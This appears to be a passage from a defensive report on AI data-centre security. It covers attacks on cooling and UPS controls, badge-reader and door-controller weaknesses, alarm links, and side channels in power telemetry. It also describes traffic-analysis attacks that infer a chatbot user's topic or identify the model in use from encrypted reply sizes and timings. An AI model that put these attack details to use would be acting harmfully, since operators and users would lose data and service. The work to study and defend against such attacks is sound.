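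### How quickly a rack heats up

The time available to react depends on how much heat the coolant can absorb. Suppose a rack draws 120 kilowatts and holds 200 litres of water-based coolant, and heat removal stops while the pumps keep running.

Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.18 kilojoules. The 200 litres weigh about 200 kilograms, so each degree takes 836 kilojoules. The rack gives off 120 kilojoules every second, so the coolant warms by about 0.14 °C a second, or 10 °C in about 70 seconds.

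The real rise would be slower than this simple sum suggests, because the pipes, plates and heat exchanger also absorb heat and some escapes into the air of the hall. Antifreeze in the coolant would make the rise slightly faster, because the mixture holds less heat than pure water. If the pumps stopped too, the average coolant temperature would be a poor guide, since the small amount of coolant inside the plates could overheat within seconds. The effect of a 10 °C rise depends on how close the coolant was to its limit at the start.

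The most important omission is that the chips slow down as they warm and eventually shut off, which reduces the heat they produce. An attack on cooling is therefore more likely to halt a training run than to destroy the chips, though repeated overheating can shorten their life. Even so, the first response has to be automatic, because a minute or so is too short for someone to read an alarm, find the right valve and turn it by hand.

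### Two accidents

Neither of the following events was an attack, but they give an idea of the harm one could do.

On 28 November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre near Chicago halted trading at CME, one of the world's largest futures exchanges, for about ten hours. CME had a backup site but did not switch to it because early information suggested the outage would be short. An intruder who falsified the cooling plant's readings could encourage the same mistake. At an AI company, a stoppage of this length would interrupt service to customers or delay a training run by about ten hours, plus the time needed to redo any work since the last checkpoint.

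In the second accident, on 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand from many data centres dropped off the grid. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the data centres' own protection had moved them to backup power, without the utility disconnecting any of them. Some UPS controls counted the dips, switched to backup after three within a minute and stayed there until staff reconnected them by hand.

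In 2024, similar settings at many sites turned a local fault into a regional event. An intruder with access to enough UPS units could deliberately cause a comparable drop in demand, and an "output off" command would also stop the servers. But the grid did not collapse in 2024, because operators brought the raised voltage back down. The American Security Project's warning that swings of just over 100 megawatts could threaten cascading failures therefore looks too strong for a single drop on a large grid. Repeated swings, or a site on a weaker grid, could be more dangerous.

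### Testing the defences

A local interlock best fits the 70-second problem because it acts by itself when a measurement passes a limit, like a thermostat wired straight to a pump, and needs no network. An intruder must not be able to change that limit. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026) reports that the agencies' advice includes safe setpoint limits for the devices downstream of a controller. If the limits were stored only in the controller, an intruder could change them as easily as the French alarms were disabled.

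An interlock that shuts down an overheating rack protects the hardware but still causes the downtime a saboteur wants. Where the design allows, it is better for a fault to increase cooling. For example, a valve can spring open when it loses its signal, and a pump can default to full speed. This wastes energy but keeps the servers running. These defaults don't protect against a command that switches off a UPS, so operators who only need to monitor their UPS units should disable remote shutdown if the product permits it. A data diode would go further by letting readings leave the plant while blocking commands from outside.

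Operators can also check one set of readings against another. At a coolant flow of two litres a second, a 120-kilowatt rack should warm the coolant by about 14 °C. If the rack is drawing full power and the cooling system reports a rise of 5 °C, one of the measurements is wrong. The servers' BMCs also report temperatures over a different network, so an intruder would have to falsify both sets consistently. The check is inexpensive because most of the data already exist, but somebody has to bring them together. Those records also need protection, since power readings can reveal what a site is computing.

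Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach another. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82) recommends it for building controls as well as factories. CISA advises operators to put control systems behind firewalls and keep them separate from business networks.

The US agencies' first recommendation after the refrigeration attacks was to take controllers off the internet. This would probably help data centres less than supermarkets, judging by Informzashchita's figures as reported by CNews. Fewer than 1 per cent of the building management systems in its main sample were directly reachable from outside. But in a separate sample of data-centre equipment, 14 per cent of building management systems and 41 per cent of power distribution units were one network step from a system connected to the internet. An intruder would more likely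 get in through an office computer than by finding the equipment in an internet scan.

Segmentation also protects the servers from compromised power and cooling equipment. SecurityScorecard, a security-ratings company, found hijacked refrigeration controllers sending spam and relaying other people's traffic, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026). The company rates its overall confidence as low to medium. A controller that can relay traffic for a spammer could also carry stolen data out of a data centre, and few security teams watch such devices. However, devices within a segment still trust each other, so a compromised badge system on the same building network could send commands to the chillers. Segmentation also does not stop malware carried on USB drives, which is how Stuxnet could spread to machines with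 no internet connection.

BACnet Secure Connect, a newer form of BACnet that the standard's publisher added in 2019, encrypts messages and gives each device a certificate. As with BMCs, certificates block an unknown laptop but not a hijacked controller, and false readings from a tampered sensor would still reach the screen. Older devices need a gateway to translate for them, and the connection between the gateway and the device remains unprotected. Staff also have to renew the certificates, and an expired one could cut a chiller off from its supervisory system.

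Suppliers' access needs separate treatment because operators deliberately let it through their other defences. Abasto's *FBI Warns of Supermarket Freezer Hacks, Urges 8 Fixes* reports that the intruders who altered temperature controls at three sites of France's blood service got in through a refrigeration supplier. Some operators accept connections only from a supplier's known network addresses. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems* reports that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre called this a temporary measure. The blood-service case suggests why, since an intruder inside the supplier's network may connect from an approved address.

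The flaw in the remote login on Trane's controller was harmless while the service was off. This suggests a stricter rule, under which an operator keeps every supplier connection closed, opens it only for one agreed job, records what the engineer does and then closes it again. The drawback is that when a chiller fails at night, the supplier's engineer has to wait for someone to open the connection.

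Manual operation is the last resort. Staff cannot take over within the 70 seconds, but manual control can shorten the disruption that follows. At one Swedish shop, according to Abasto, attackers set the freezers to 50 °C and the staff could not reset them. At the blood service, alarms reached the right people, who responded before any blood was lost. A data centre can't move its racks to another room, so its staff need pumps and valves that they can switch to local control, written settings to return them to, and practice. They also need clean offline copies of the controllers' software, or they may be running the plant by hand for days. A very large site may have too many valves for the night shift to operate manually.

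### Equipment too old to patch

Operators object that much of this advice assumes they can update their equipment. Chillers and switchgear last for decades, and some makers stop supporting a controller long before its owner replaces it. Even supported controllers are awkward to patch. According to CNews, staff must check that new firmware works with every sensor, gateway and supervisory program, then agree a time with the people who run the plant. A bad update could stop the cooling, so staff postpone updates until the next maintenance period, and sometimes postpone them again.

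This is partly true of the attacked refrigeration controllers. Some were older Danfoss models that no longer received security updates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw*. In November 2026 Danfoss disclosed another critical flaw, in its AK-SM 8xxA series, and had no patch ready. But other victims had newer Danfoss controllers with outdated firmware, and the objection doesn't apply to those cases. Danfoss and Copeland have released updates for affected models, according to RWTA's *When the Temperature Says Everything is Fine…But It Isn’t*.

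It is also weaker for data centres than for shops. A well-designed data centre has spare chillers, pumps and UPS units, so engineers can take one out of service and update its controller without stopping the servers. Where no patch exists, SP 800-82 allows for compensating controls, which are other protections that make up for the missing one. These would be a firewall that admits commands only from one or two named machines, a hardwired temperature limit downstream of the controller and monitoring of the traffic around it. Danfoss's interim advice was similar: keep the device off the internet, put remote access behind a protected connection and turn on its stricter security mode.

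A company building a new AI site can address these flaws most easily, because it can require BACnet Secure Connect, local interlocks and a guaranteed period of updates in its purchase contracts. It still has to decide who will look after the controls once they are running. Informzashchita blames slow patching less on the technology than on building management systems often having no one responsible for their security. InfoQ warned of the same problem with BMCs.

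## Door, camera and alarm links: a data centre taken offline

Guards rely mainly on door contacts, cameras and alarms to learn that somebody is at a cable, a rack or a chiller. An intruder who controls the links behind these devices can tamper with other equipment for longer before anyone comes. BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete* presents a "case study-style scenario" in which an attack reaches both the cooling and the badge system of a midsized data centre and takes it offline for about three hours. BRG, a consultancy that advises on cybersecurity and insurance claims, names no site, and the scenario is an illustration, not evidence that such an attack happened. But researchers have found some of the same weaknesses in real equipment.

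### From the badge to the guard room

When someone holds a badge to a reader, the reader picks up the badge's number by radio and sends it along a cable to a door controller, a small computer normally on the secure side of the wall. The controller checks its stored list and, if the number is valid for that door at that hour, operates a relay that releases the lock. A server elsewhere sends the controllers their lists and collects a record of every entry. Because each controller stores its own list, doors can keep working when the server is unreachable.

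The cable behind the card reader is often the weakest part, because the reader has to be on the public side of the door. Many readers still use Wiegand, an old wiring standard that sends card numbers unencrypted. *Badge of Shame*, from the security-testing firm Bishop Fox, mentions a small device that fits on these wires and records every number that passes. An intruder can copy a recorded number onto another card, and the server will log the entry under the real holder's name.

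Controllers usually reach the server over the building's data network, and whether they encrypt that traffic depends on the product and its settings. Cameras send video over a similar network to a recorder, and guards watch the video from their control room. The usual streaming protocol leaves the video unencrypted unless an installer turns on its secure version.

A simple door contact sends no data, so the alarm panel monitors it by measuring the electrical resistance of the circuit. A cut wire changes the reading, but a normal reading doesn't prove that the sensor is still connected. The panel reports to the guard room or to an outside monitoring centre. For internet connections, many manufacturers follow DC-09, a standard from a US trade body, the Security Industry Association (2026). The 2026 revision lets operators change encryption keys regularly, but it still supports older message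 formats, so buyers have to check which format a panel uses.

### What OSDP adds

The Open Supervised Device Protocol (OSDP) replaces Wiegand on the reader cable. Its original developers transferred it to the Security Industry Association, a trade body, in 2012, according to the association's *Open Supervised Device Protocol (OSDP)*. Wiegand carries data only from the reader, while OSDP works in both directions, so the controller can continuously check that the reader is present and detect tampering. OSDP's Secure Channel mode encrypts the card numbers with AES-128, a standard cipher, according to Axis Communications' *Why choose OSDP over Wiegand in access control*.

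In 2023 Bishop Fox described five ways in which this protection could fail without anyone breaking the cipher.

| Weakness | What it permits | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption is optional | Some products sold as supporting OSDP send everything unencrypted | Products that have passed the OSDP Verified tests, with encryption turned on |
| The reader's first message, which lists its features, is unencrypted | A device on the cable can alter the list, and some controllers then continue without encryption | A controller set to refuse unencrypted readers |
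| Staff leave the controller in installation mode | An intruder can obtain the encryption key by requesting it | Turning the mode off after each installation |
| Products keep the example keys from sample code | An attacker can guess the key | OSDP Verified products, with a random key |
| The controller sends a new reader its key over the door's own cable | A tap already on the cable can record the key | Setting the key over a short, inspected cable before mounting the reader |

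The last weakness is that the key travels unencrypted when a reader is set up, and it is the hardest to remove because no setting fixes it. Axis Communications warns of this in the manual for one of its readers and tells installers to keep all the wiring under supervision. A reader that suddenly fails is therefore suspicious, because an attacker may have disabled it to intercept the key sent to its replacement. Bishop Fox advises staff to treat every tamper alarm as an attack.

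In *Black Hat 2023 Session Underscores Importance of Implementing OSDP Properly* (2023), the Security Industry Association attributed the findings to poorly designed products and careless installation. That is only partly fair, because the protocol itself lacked a safe way to deliver keys. The association also said it would mark Bishop Fox's recommendations for revision in version 2.3. In October 2024, the Security Industry Association (2024) released OSDP version 2.2.2, which still used AES-128.

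A stronger mode, Secure Channel 2, uses a 256-bit key, according to the Security Industry Association's *The State of Industry Standards in 2026* (2026). A longer key alone would not fix any of the five weaknesses. The same report describes a new kind of badge that prevents cloning by never revealing its private key, but operators still need to protect the wires behind the reader.

### The attack in BRG's scenario

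BRG had taken sensible precautions at its data centre. It controlled entry with badge readers and biometric checks, kept the server halls, UPS rooms and cooling plant separate, and had hardened its ordinary computers. But it treated the doors and the cooling as building equipment and left them out of its cybersecurity assessments.

The attacker first sent a phishing email to a technician at the firm that serviced the cooling, then used the stolen login to enter the building management system. Several technicians shared credentials for that system, and it didn't require a second proof of identity. It also kept few records of administrators' actions, and the intrusion raised no alert. The attacker then suppressed the temperature alarms, gradually reduced the cooling in one hall and falsified the readings on the operators' screens.

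Within forty minutes the hall was too hot and servers were shutting themselves down. The backup cooling did not start. Safety interlocks cut the power to the room, and the remaining capacity was too small to take over its work. An AI site might have less time because liquid-cooled racks heat up quickly.

Meanwhile, the door system's logs showed that someone was cloning badges. BRG blames the access panels' outdated firmware, door controllers that gave no tamper alerts, and the failure to compare door logs with the computer team's monitoring.

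BRG doesn't explain what the attacker wanted the badges for. The hall would have overheated without them, because every step that caused the outage went through the building management system. The badges matter more as a missed warning, because the door logs still contained real evidence of an intruder while the operators were looking at false temperatures. A tamper alert might have brought a guard to the hall, who would have noticed the heat.

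Staff recovered by inspecting the hall in person, switching the cooling to manual control and cutting off the supplier's connection. The computing and facilities teams worked separately at first and recognised the attack only after escalating the problem to each other. The repairs included temperature sensors that the building management system does not control, and one monitoring system for both door and building logs. The operator would probably bear the loss itself, because BRG expects a three-hour outage to fall within an insurance policy's waiting period.

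BRG calls attacks of this kind "increasingly common" but gives no count. The individual steps it describes are more believable, since the French refrigeration attacks also involved access through a supplier and disabled temperature alerts.

### A flaw in the door controllers themselves

An encrypted reader cable is little use if an intruder controls the device at its far end. In 2022 the security company Trellix showed that an intruder could take control of HID Mercury boards, which more than 20 manufacturers build into their door systems. Its researchers copied a board's software through the board's test ports, then searched that software for faults that someone could exploit over a network.

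The researchers found eight flaws, six of which required no login to exploit. They combined two of them to take full control of a board remotely and run their own program alongside the genuine one. The program could unlock any door the board controlled and hide its activity from the alarms and logs. The worst flaw had a severity score of 10.0 out of 10.

According to Trellix, only four of the eight flaws reported in The Record's *8 zero day vulnerabilities discovered in popular industrial control system from Carrier* were new, although the article gives the impression that all eight were. The four older flaws already had patches but had never appeared in the public catalogue of flaws, so owners may not have known the updates were urgent.

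CISA's *Carrier LenelS2 HID Mercury access panels* lists nine affected models, all from Carrier's LenelS2 brand. CISA knew of no public exploit when it wrote the notice. Carrier told owners to install new firmware and said they could also switch off the controllers' web login page. For the worst flaw, NIST's *CVE-2022-31481 Detail* lists 1.302 and 1.296 as the first unaffected versions for the two board families. The Record reported that updates fixed most of the flaws, but some needed other measures.

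HID confirmed that the flaws affected certain controllers from every manufacturer using its boards. Owners had to get the fix from their own suppliers, much as server owners later did with AMI's flaw. The product was on a US government list of approved equipment, but Trellix warns that such approval does not necessarily mean a product was rigorously tested.

### How a silent alarm gives an intruder time

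Walls and locks only delay an intruder, and the delay is useful only if guards are already on their way. Suppose a steel cage around a cable room takes eight minutes to cut through, and guards arrive five minutes after an alarm. If the alarm sounds at the first cut, they arrive three minutes before the intruder gets through. If it never sounds, the intruder has until the next patrol, which might be two hours away, and a stronger cage would add only a few minutes of delay.

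Two hours could be enough to fit a tap, open a rack or change the valves on a cooling loop. Alarmed conduit doesn't help protect a cable if the alarm never reaches the guards. An intruder can also cause repeated false alarms until the guards stop responding. BRG lists alert fatigue among the reasons staff in its scenario ignored early signs of trouble.

A stolen video feed helps an intruder choose when and where to enter. A few weeks of footage could show when patrols pass, how many guards work at night, which doors people hold open and how quickly anyone responds to an alarm. It would also show which areas the cameras miss. A camera near a keypad might record door codes, and one inside a hall might record screens, equipment labels and cable routes. Loading-bay footage could show what hardware a company is installing and roughly how much.

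If the intruder can also alter the feed, the guards may see an empty corridor while someone is standing in it. ONVIF, which sets common standards for security cameras, is developing ways to authenticate video, according to the Security Industry Association. Authentication would expose a substituted picture but would not stop anyone from watching the real one. ONVIF lists more than 35,000 conforming products, and operators will probably keep many existing cameras for years.

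### Rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets

US intelligence agencies have detailed rules for protecting alarm lines. The ICS 705 standard covers sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms and buildings where staff handle especially sensitive intelligence. The detailed requirements are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). That version is still in force, though a revision is coming, according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield.

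Cables between the sensors and the alarm's control unit should stay inside the SCIF. Any that leave must carry encrypted signals or run through metal pipe or ducting with permanently sealed joints. The line from the control unit to the monitoring station needs encryption that meets US federal standards, unless the official who accredits the room approves another method. The alarm system must be independent of fire, water and other building systems. In BRG's scenario, by contrast, the building management system was connected to the door system.

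When an alarm line fails, the rules also require cleared staff to occupy the room until the system works again, or guards to watch the outside continuously. A technician must start repairs within four hours. Tamper switches remain active even while people are working in the room, and a failed sensor causes a continuous alarm. If an alarmed area has more than one false alarm in 30 days, staff must find and correct the cause.

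Each alarm must be treated as an unauthorised entry until someone resolves it. A cleared person must arrive within 60 minutes, or within another time the accrediting official approves. The draft SL5 standard for AI sites sets its own response times.

Under the rules, security depends less on electronic door locks. Where nobody recognises visitors by sight, each person needs two of a badge, a code and a biometric check, so a cloned badge alone is not enough. Staff may not rely on an electronic access system to secure an empty SCIF. They must lock it with an approved combination lock and turn on the alarm. An intruder might use the Mercury flaws to release the electronic lock but would still face the combination lock.

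A US defence checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Vault/Secure Room Storage Standards* (2025), rates failure to protect these alarm signals as a high-severity problem because someone could then take or compromise classified material undetected.

AI companies could adopt much of this. Encryption and separate wiring are easiest to include in a new building, and an operator can post a guard when a line fails. Staff can lock and alarm a SCIF when they leave, but technicians may enter a data hall at any hour to replace failed parts. Motion alarms are less useful in a data hall, so guards depend more on door records and cameras, and on the links that carry their data.

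### What commercial standards ask

For commercial sites, the international standard is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures — Part 6* (2024). It uses risk analysis, Protection Classes for different spaces and levels of access control, and covers unauthorised entry, intrusion and fire. Its stated scope covers data-centre spaces and the systems inside them but does not mention encryption or cables that leave those spaces. An operator who cites the standard in a building contract would be wise to specify protection for the reader, camera and alarm links separately.

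The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles*, published in 2026, sets out 12 principles for physical security. One is that every product should have its protections switched on by default. The association's own OSDP standard fell short of this when Bishop Fox examined it, because encryption was optional. Another is that operators should replace default passwords and monitor security logs. Monitoring would address the unread door logs in BRG's scenario.

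None of the 12 mentions encryption, reader wiring or alarm lines. The trade body intends them as the foundation for more detailed guidance.

The Security Industry Association also recommends using fewer brands and models, since this makes updates easier. The Mercury case shows the drawback, which is that if every door at a site uses the same board, one flaw may affect them all. Buying from several suppliers might not help, because they may all use that board. For the few rooms where an intruder could do the most harm, such as those where outside cables enter, an operator could add a lock that no door controller can open.

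## Operational data: what logs, power readings and traffic patterns reveal

In BRG's scenario, the door logs could have exposed the intruder if anyone had read them. Such records are just as useful to an intruder who reads them first. The links in an AI data centre carry many secrets besides model weights, most of them small.

Training code and settings show how a company builds its models. Experiment results show which ideas worked, so a rival who has them can skip the failures. Job schedules show when a large training run starts and how many chips it uses. Users' prompts may contain medical histories or plans for unreleased products. Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, let an intruder into other systems, and network maps help the intruder choose which ones to enter. All of this crosses the administration network during normal work, and some of it ends up in logs. For example,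 a job that crashes may write its settings, file locations and even a password into an error message.

Anyone who can read operational logs can learn from them with little analysis. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading them, but a computer's power use and the pattern of its encrypted traffic still depend on what it is doing. Researchers have measured how much an outsider can infer from both.

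### Why small secrets are hard to contain

According to RAND's report on algorithmic insights (the methods behind AI models), better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who steals a method can use it to improve every model they build afterwards, if they have the chips, data and engineers to do so, whereas a stolen weight file gives them a single model that is ready to run.

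A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, and RAND's scale for weights bans them from laptops at SL2 and above. RAND doubts that any company could isolate its methods as completely, because they are widely spread and many engineers need them for their work. A valuable method can also be brief enough to pass on in conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

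RAND's main remedy is to divide the work into compartments, so that few people or machines have all the information. It sets out five insight security levels (ISLs), which correspond to the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. Each level adds to the one below.

| Level | Main additions | Cost to daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection, private copies of AI models for internal tests | Very little |
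| ISL2 | Encrypted devices, access according to role, sensitive research only for teams that need it | Little |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, sensitivity labels on documents, software that blocks leaks, no removable media | Noticeable limits on how people work |
| ISL4 | Research networks with no outside connection, encryption between compartments, shielded rooms, travel rules | Changes to how the whole company operates |
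| ISL5 | Complete isolation, nobody in more than one top compartment, no remote work, living quarters on site | Severe; no exceptions even when systems are down |

These levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts, not on tests. The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about protection against side channels, which are signals a machine gives off unintentionally, such as changes in its power use. Some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether such protection was worth its cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered it essential for defending against states.

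RAND's levels are also only for methods. Credentials, prompts and network maps are just as compact, and an operator has to protect them separately.

### Ninety-three days or eighty seconds

An operator can slow a theft by limiting how fast data may leave the site, as the draft SL5 standard does. Suppose the limit is 1 megabit a second and a thief uses all of it. A 1-terabyte weight file contains 8 trillion bits, so it would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to leave. Staff have a fair chance of noticing a transfer that lasts three months. But a 10-megabyte set of code and settings contains only 80 million bits and would leave in 80 seconds.

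If the limit were a hundred times tighter, the weights would take 25 years to send, but the code would still take only a little over two hours. To make the code take 93 days to send, the operator would have to allow only 10 bits, or roughly one typed character, a second. Outbound limits sized for weights therefore do not protect small secrets. For those, the operator has to control which data leave and who can send them.

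Sending telemetry off site makes even the bandwidth limit for model weights hard to keep. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) reports that 100,000 AI chips produce terabytes of measurements a day. One terabyte a day averages 93 megabits a second. A site that sends all its telemetry to an outside monitoring service needs at least that much outbound capacity, which is enough to transfer a 1-terabyte weight file in a day.

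### What power readings show

During training, large numbers of chips calculate at high power, then exchange results over the compute fabric at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference, in which chips process users' requests, has no such steady rhythm because requests arrive irregularly and vary in length.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 open language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on language models that were not among those examples. The weight update during training was the easiest step to recognise. The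 experiment covered a single chip, and a spy would need to reach its power cable.

A spy who can read a site's telemetry does not need a probe. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA chips report routinely, including power, temperature and memory use, and sampled them once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, their classifier identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. A classifier built on data from one data-centre chip usually scored above 90 per cent on another, but one built on data from consumer graphics cards often scored below 50 per cent. A spy would therefore need data from data-centre chips, which anyone can rent.

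A meter on the whole building might be enough to detect AI training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the total power of a data centre and followed the once-a-second cycle as it sped up and slowed down. They detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. This is the least certain of the three results because it comes entirely from simulated data. Other equipment with a similar cycle would also trigger the detector.

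All three projects aim to help inspectors enforce agreements on AI, so they assume the operator has something to hide. A spy could take the same measurements, usually more easily, because most operators do not try to disguise their work. The information would be of modest value. A rival who knew that a site was training a model could infer that a new release was coming, and a saboteur could infer when an outage would do the most damage.

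Power traces may also contain clues to a model's design, which is more valuable information. *Energon* (2025) found that traces from data-centre chips differed with a model's number of layers and attention heads, two basic features of its structure. But the researchers knew what each chip was running, and matching a trace to a known model is easier than working out the structure of one that nobody outside the company has seen.

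### What encrypted conversations show

A chatbot usually sends its reply in pieces while the model is still producing the rest. Each piece contains one or more tokens, the words or parts of words that language models process. Encryption hides the text but hardly changes its length, so anyone watching the connection can still see how big each piece is. They can also see the time between pieces.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether those two measurements reveal the topic. The Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each one to a model 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted replies and trained classifiers to pick out the target topic. Some of the 100 versions appeared only in the final test, so the classifiers could not succeed just by memorising particular wordings.

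They repeated this for 28 commercial models. For 17 of them, the best classifier scored above 97 per cent on a measure that rewards both finding the target conversations and avoiding false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or then estimated that, if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, an attacker could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 models.

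That estimate is fragile. For three of OpenAI's models, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 100 to 10.5 per cent if the attacker looks for half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. One false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary questions would account for a fall of that size. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution because they projected these figures from a much smaller test. They also studied only single questions on one topic, and a longer conversation might reveal more. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defences between August and October 2025, after the measurements. Other providers declined or did not respond.

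Traffic can also reveal which model is answering. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models. Their classifier identified the right model 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Its accuracy was lower, at 76.7 per cent, when sorting requests into six types, such as coding or summarising.

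The researchers also recorded traffic from groups of AI agents working together and identified, with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy, which of ten kinds of task a group was doing. They could still identify the task from just one agent's traffic. An AI company that uses agents in its research could reveal something about that research through their traffic.

### What a spy would have to do at a real site

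The experimenters could put their instruments anywhere, but a spy would need physical access to do the same. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) notes that more than 90 per cent of public data centres rent space to several companies. Shah and Feldman argue that a neighbouring tenant or a maintenance contractor could plant a device near another company's racks, though they cite no case of it. An intruder who already controls a BMC or a networked power unit could read the power figures without planting a device.

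*Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a shared building in which tenants use a common price to agree on reductions in power use at peak times. A dishonest tenant could watch the price during a neighbour's usual working hours and infer whether the neighbour's load is heavy or light. This scenario is hypothetical, but the attacker would need only an ordinary tenancy and no special equipment.

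The spy would also need labelled examples from similar machines running similar work. Rented chips and open models could supply some of these, but not traces of an unreleased model. An operator may also change the software at any time.

A cable leaving an AI data centre carries many conversations at once, and link encryption may hide which data belong to which. Separating them is probably the hardest part of spying on users through a tapped fibre. Pouryousef and colleagues assumed that the observer already knows where each conversation begins and ends, and that the model in use is always one the classifier was trained on. McDonald and Bar Or recorded replies on the machines that had sent the prompts. Someone tapping the fibre has a harder job than an internet provider watching one customer, so users' prompts are most exposed near the user, where the data centre's guards and cables offer no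 protection.

### Sending fewer fields

The easiest defence is not to record secrets. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes this for AI that runs on or near users' devices. Its monitoring system never stores prompts or replies, adds random noise to each report and waits for at least 1,000 reports before sending any. A data centre could similarly replace job names with random numbers and remove the free text from error messages before they leave the site. Public cloud providers already restrict access to hardware readings because of side channels, according to *Energy-Aware Computing*.

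Cutting detail from shared logs makes faults harder for engineers to diagnose. An error message may be the only clue to why a job crashed, and a supplier who receives only a fault code will ask for more. An operator can keep the full records on site for a few weeks and release individual entries when an engineer needs them. Removing the hardware readings would be a mistake, because the nine that Rahman and Tajdari used include the temperature and power figures that show a chip is failing.

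### Averaging and adding noise

Averaging power readings hides training well when the meter covers the whole building. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, reporting average power over each second instead of instantaneous power weakened the training signal about a hundredfold. But Rahman and Tajdari reached 98.2 per cent with readings only once a second, because they had nine measurements from each chip. Averages of individual chips' readings would probably have to cover a much longer period to hide as much.

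Longer averages also hide faults. A one-minute average would barely have shown the voltage dips in Virginia in 2024, and a rack that has lost its cooling could overheat before a five-minute average showed a problem. Automatic protection and on-site engineers therefore need the raw readings, while a supplier or an outside monitoring service can often manage with averages. Sending them only averages also cuts the volume of telemetry, since one-minute averages need a sixtieth of the capacity of one-second readings.

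Adding random noise to operational records reduces what they leak but makes them less accurate. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) examined records of how much work a model sends to each of its specialised parts, which can help an attacker discover whether a given text was in the training data. Strong noise removed about four-fifths of that extra help, but the correlation between the published records and the true ones fell from 1.0 to 0.588. Lighter noise kept the correlation at 0.924 but removed only a third. The researchers found no setting that both stopped the leak and kept the records accurate. With the stronger noise, an engineer could easily miss one slow chip among thousands.

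An operator could instead disguise the work itself, but the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, and their best detector still caught nearly all of them. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the one disguise that fooled their detector required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train a model equally well. Few companies would accept that much delay or extra computing to hide that they are training a model. Batteries that smooth a site's power demand make more sense, because they also reduce the swings that worry grid operators. Kimpson and colleagues expect that enough battery storage would erase the signal, although they did not model this.

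### Padding and constant-rate traffic

Padding adds meaningless data to disguise the size of each message. When McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, the classifier's score fell from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2 to 94.8 on one model, but worked much better on most others. Inserting fake messages lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 and doubled or tripled the traffic.

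These seemingly small reductions matter when the target topic is rare. One model in the study scored 90.1 per cent without padding, but with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the target topic, only about one in a hundred of its alarms would have been correct. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably removes the practical risk from present techniques, but warn that better ones may follow.

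Sending traffic at a constant rate gives stronger protection. The sender transmits messages of one size at fixed intervals and fills any gaps with dummy data, so a listener sees the same pattern whether the site is busy or idle. This suits routine telemetry, which sensors already report at regular intervals, but not logs, because a serious fault produces a burst of them. If a fault generates 3 gigabytes of logs and the channel carries 10 megabits a second, the last entry arrives 40 minutes late, when engineers most need it. Giving alarms priority within the constant stream solves part of the problem. Dummy traffic is poorly suited to the compute fabric, where it can delay the results that chips exchange and stall training.

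### One-way export of logs

A site can send its logs through a data diode to a separate store, so that an intruder who breaks into the store cannot use the link to reach the servers. One-way export also helps protect the evidence in the logs, because an intruder on the servers cannot reach entries that have already been sent.

It does not keep the logs' contents secret, and outgoing logs can carry stolen data. At 93 megabits a second, a 10-megabyte file disguised as log entries would leave in under a second. A filter that accepts only numbers in a fixed format would slow the theft considerably. Even so, an intruder who could hide one bit in each of nine readings per chip, every second, across 1,000 chips could send the file in about two and a half hours. If a separate machine averaged the readings over each minute before they left, sending the file would take at least six days.

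Engineers outside can no longer request a missing record or query a server for more detail about a strange reading, so somebody on site has to do it for them. The sending side also gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so operators usually send important records more than once.

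## Reading and altering traffic on fibre: the tapping of Google's links

If a cable's traffic is unencrypted, a spy can read it directly instead of drawing inferences from sizes and timings. In October 2013, The Washington Post reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had secretly broken into the fibre links between each company's data centres at Google and Yahoo around the world. Much of the traffic on those links was readable, and the agencies were copying it. They wanted emails and other user data, but an AI company that spreads its work over several sites relies on the same kind of cable.

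### What the agencies copied

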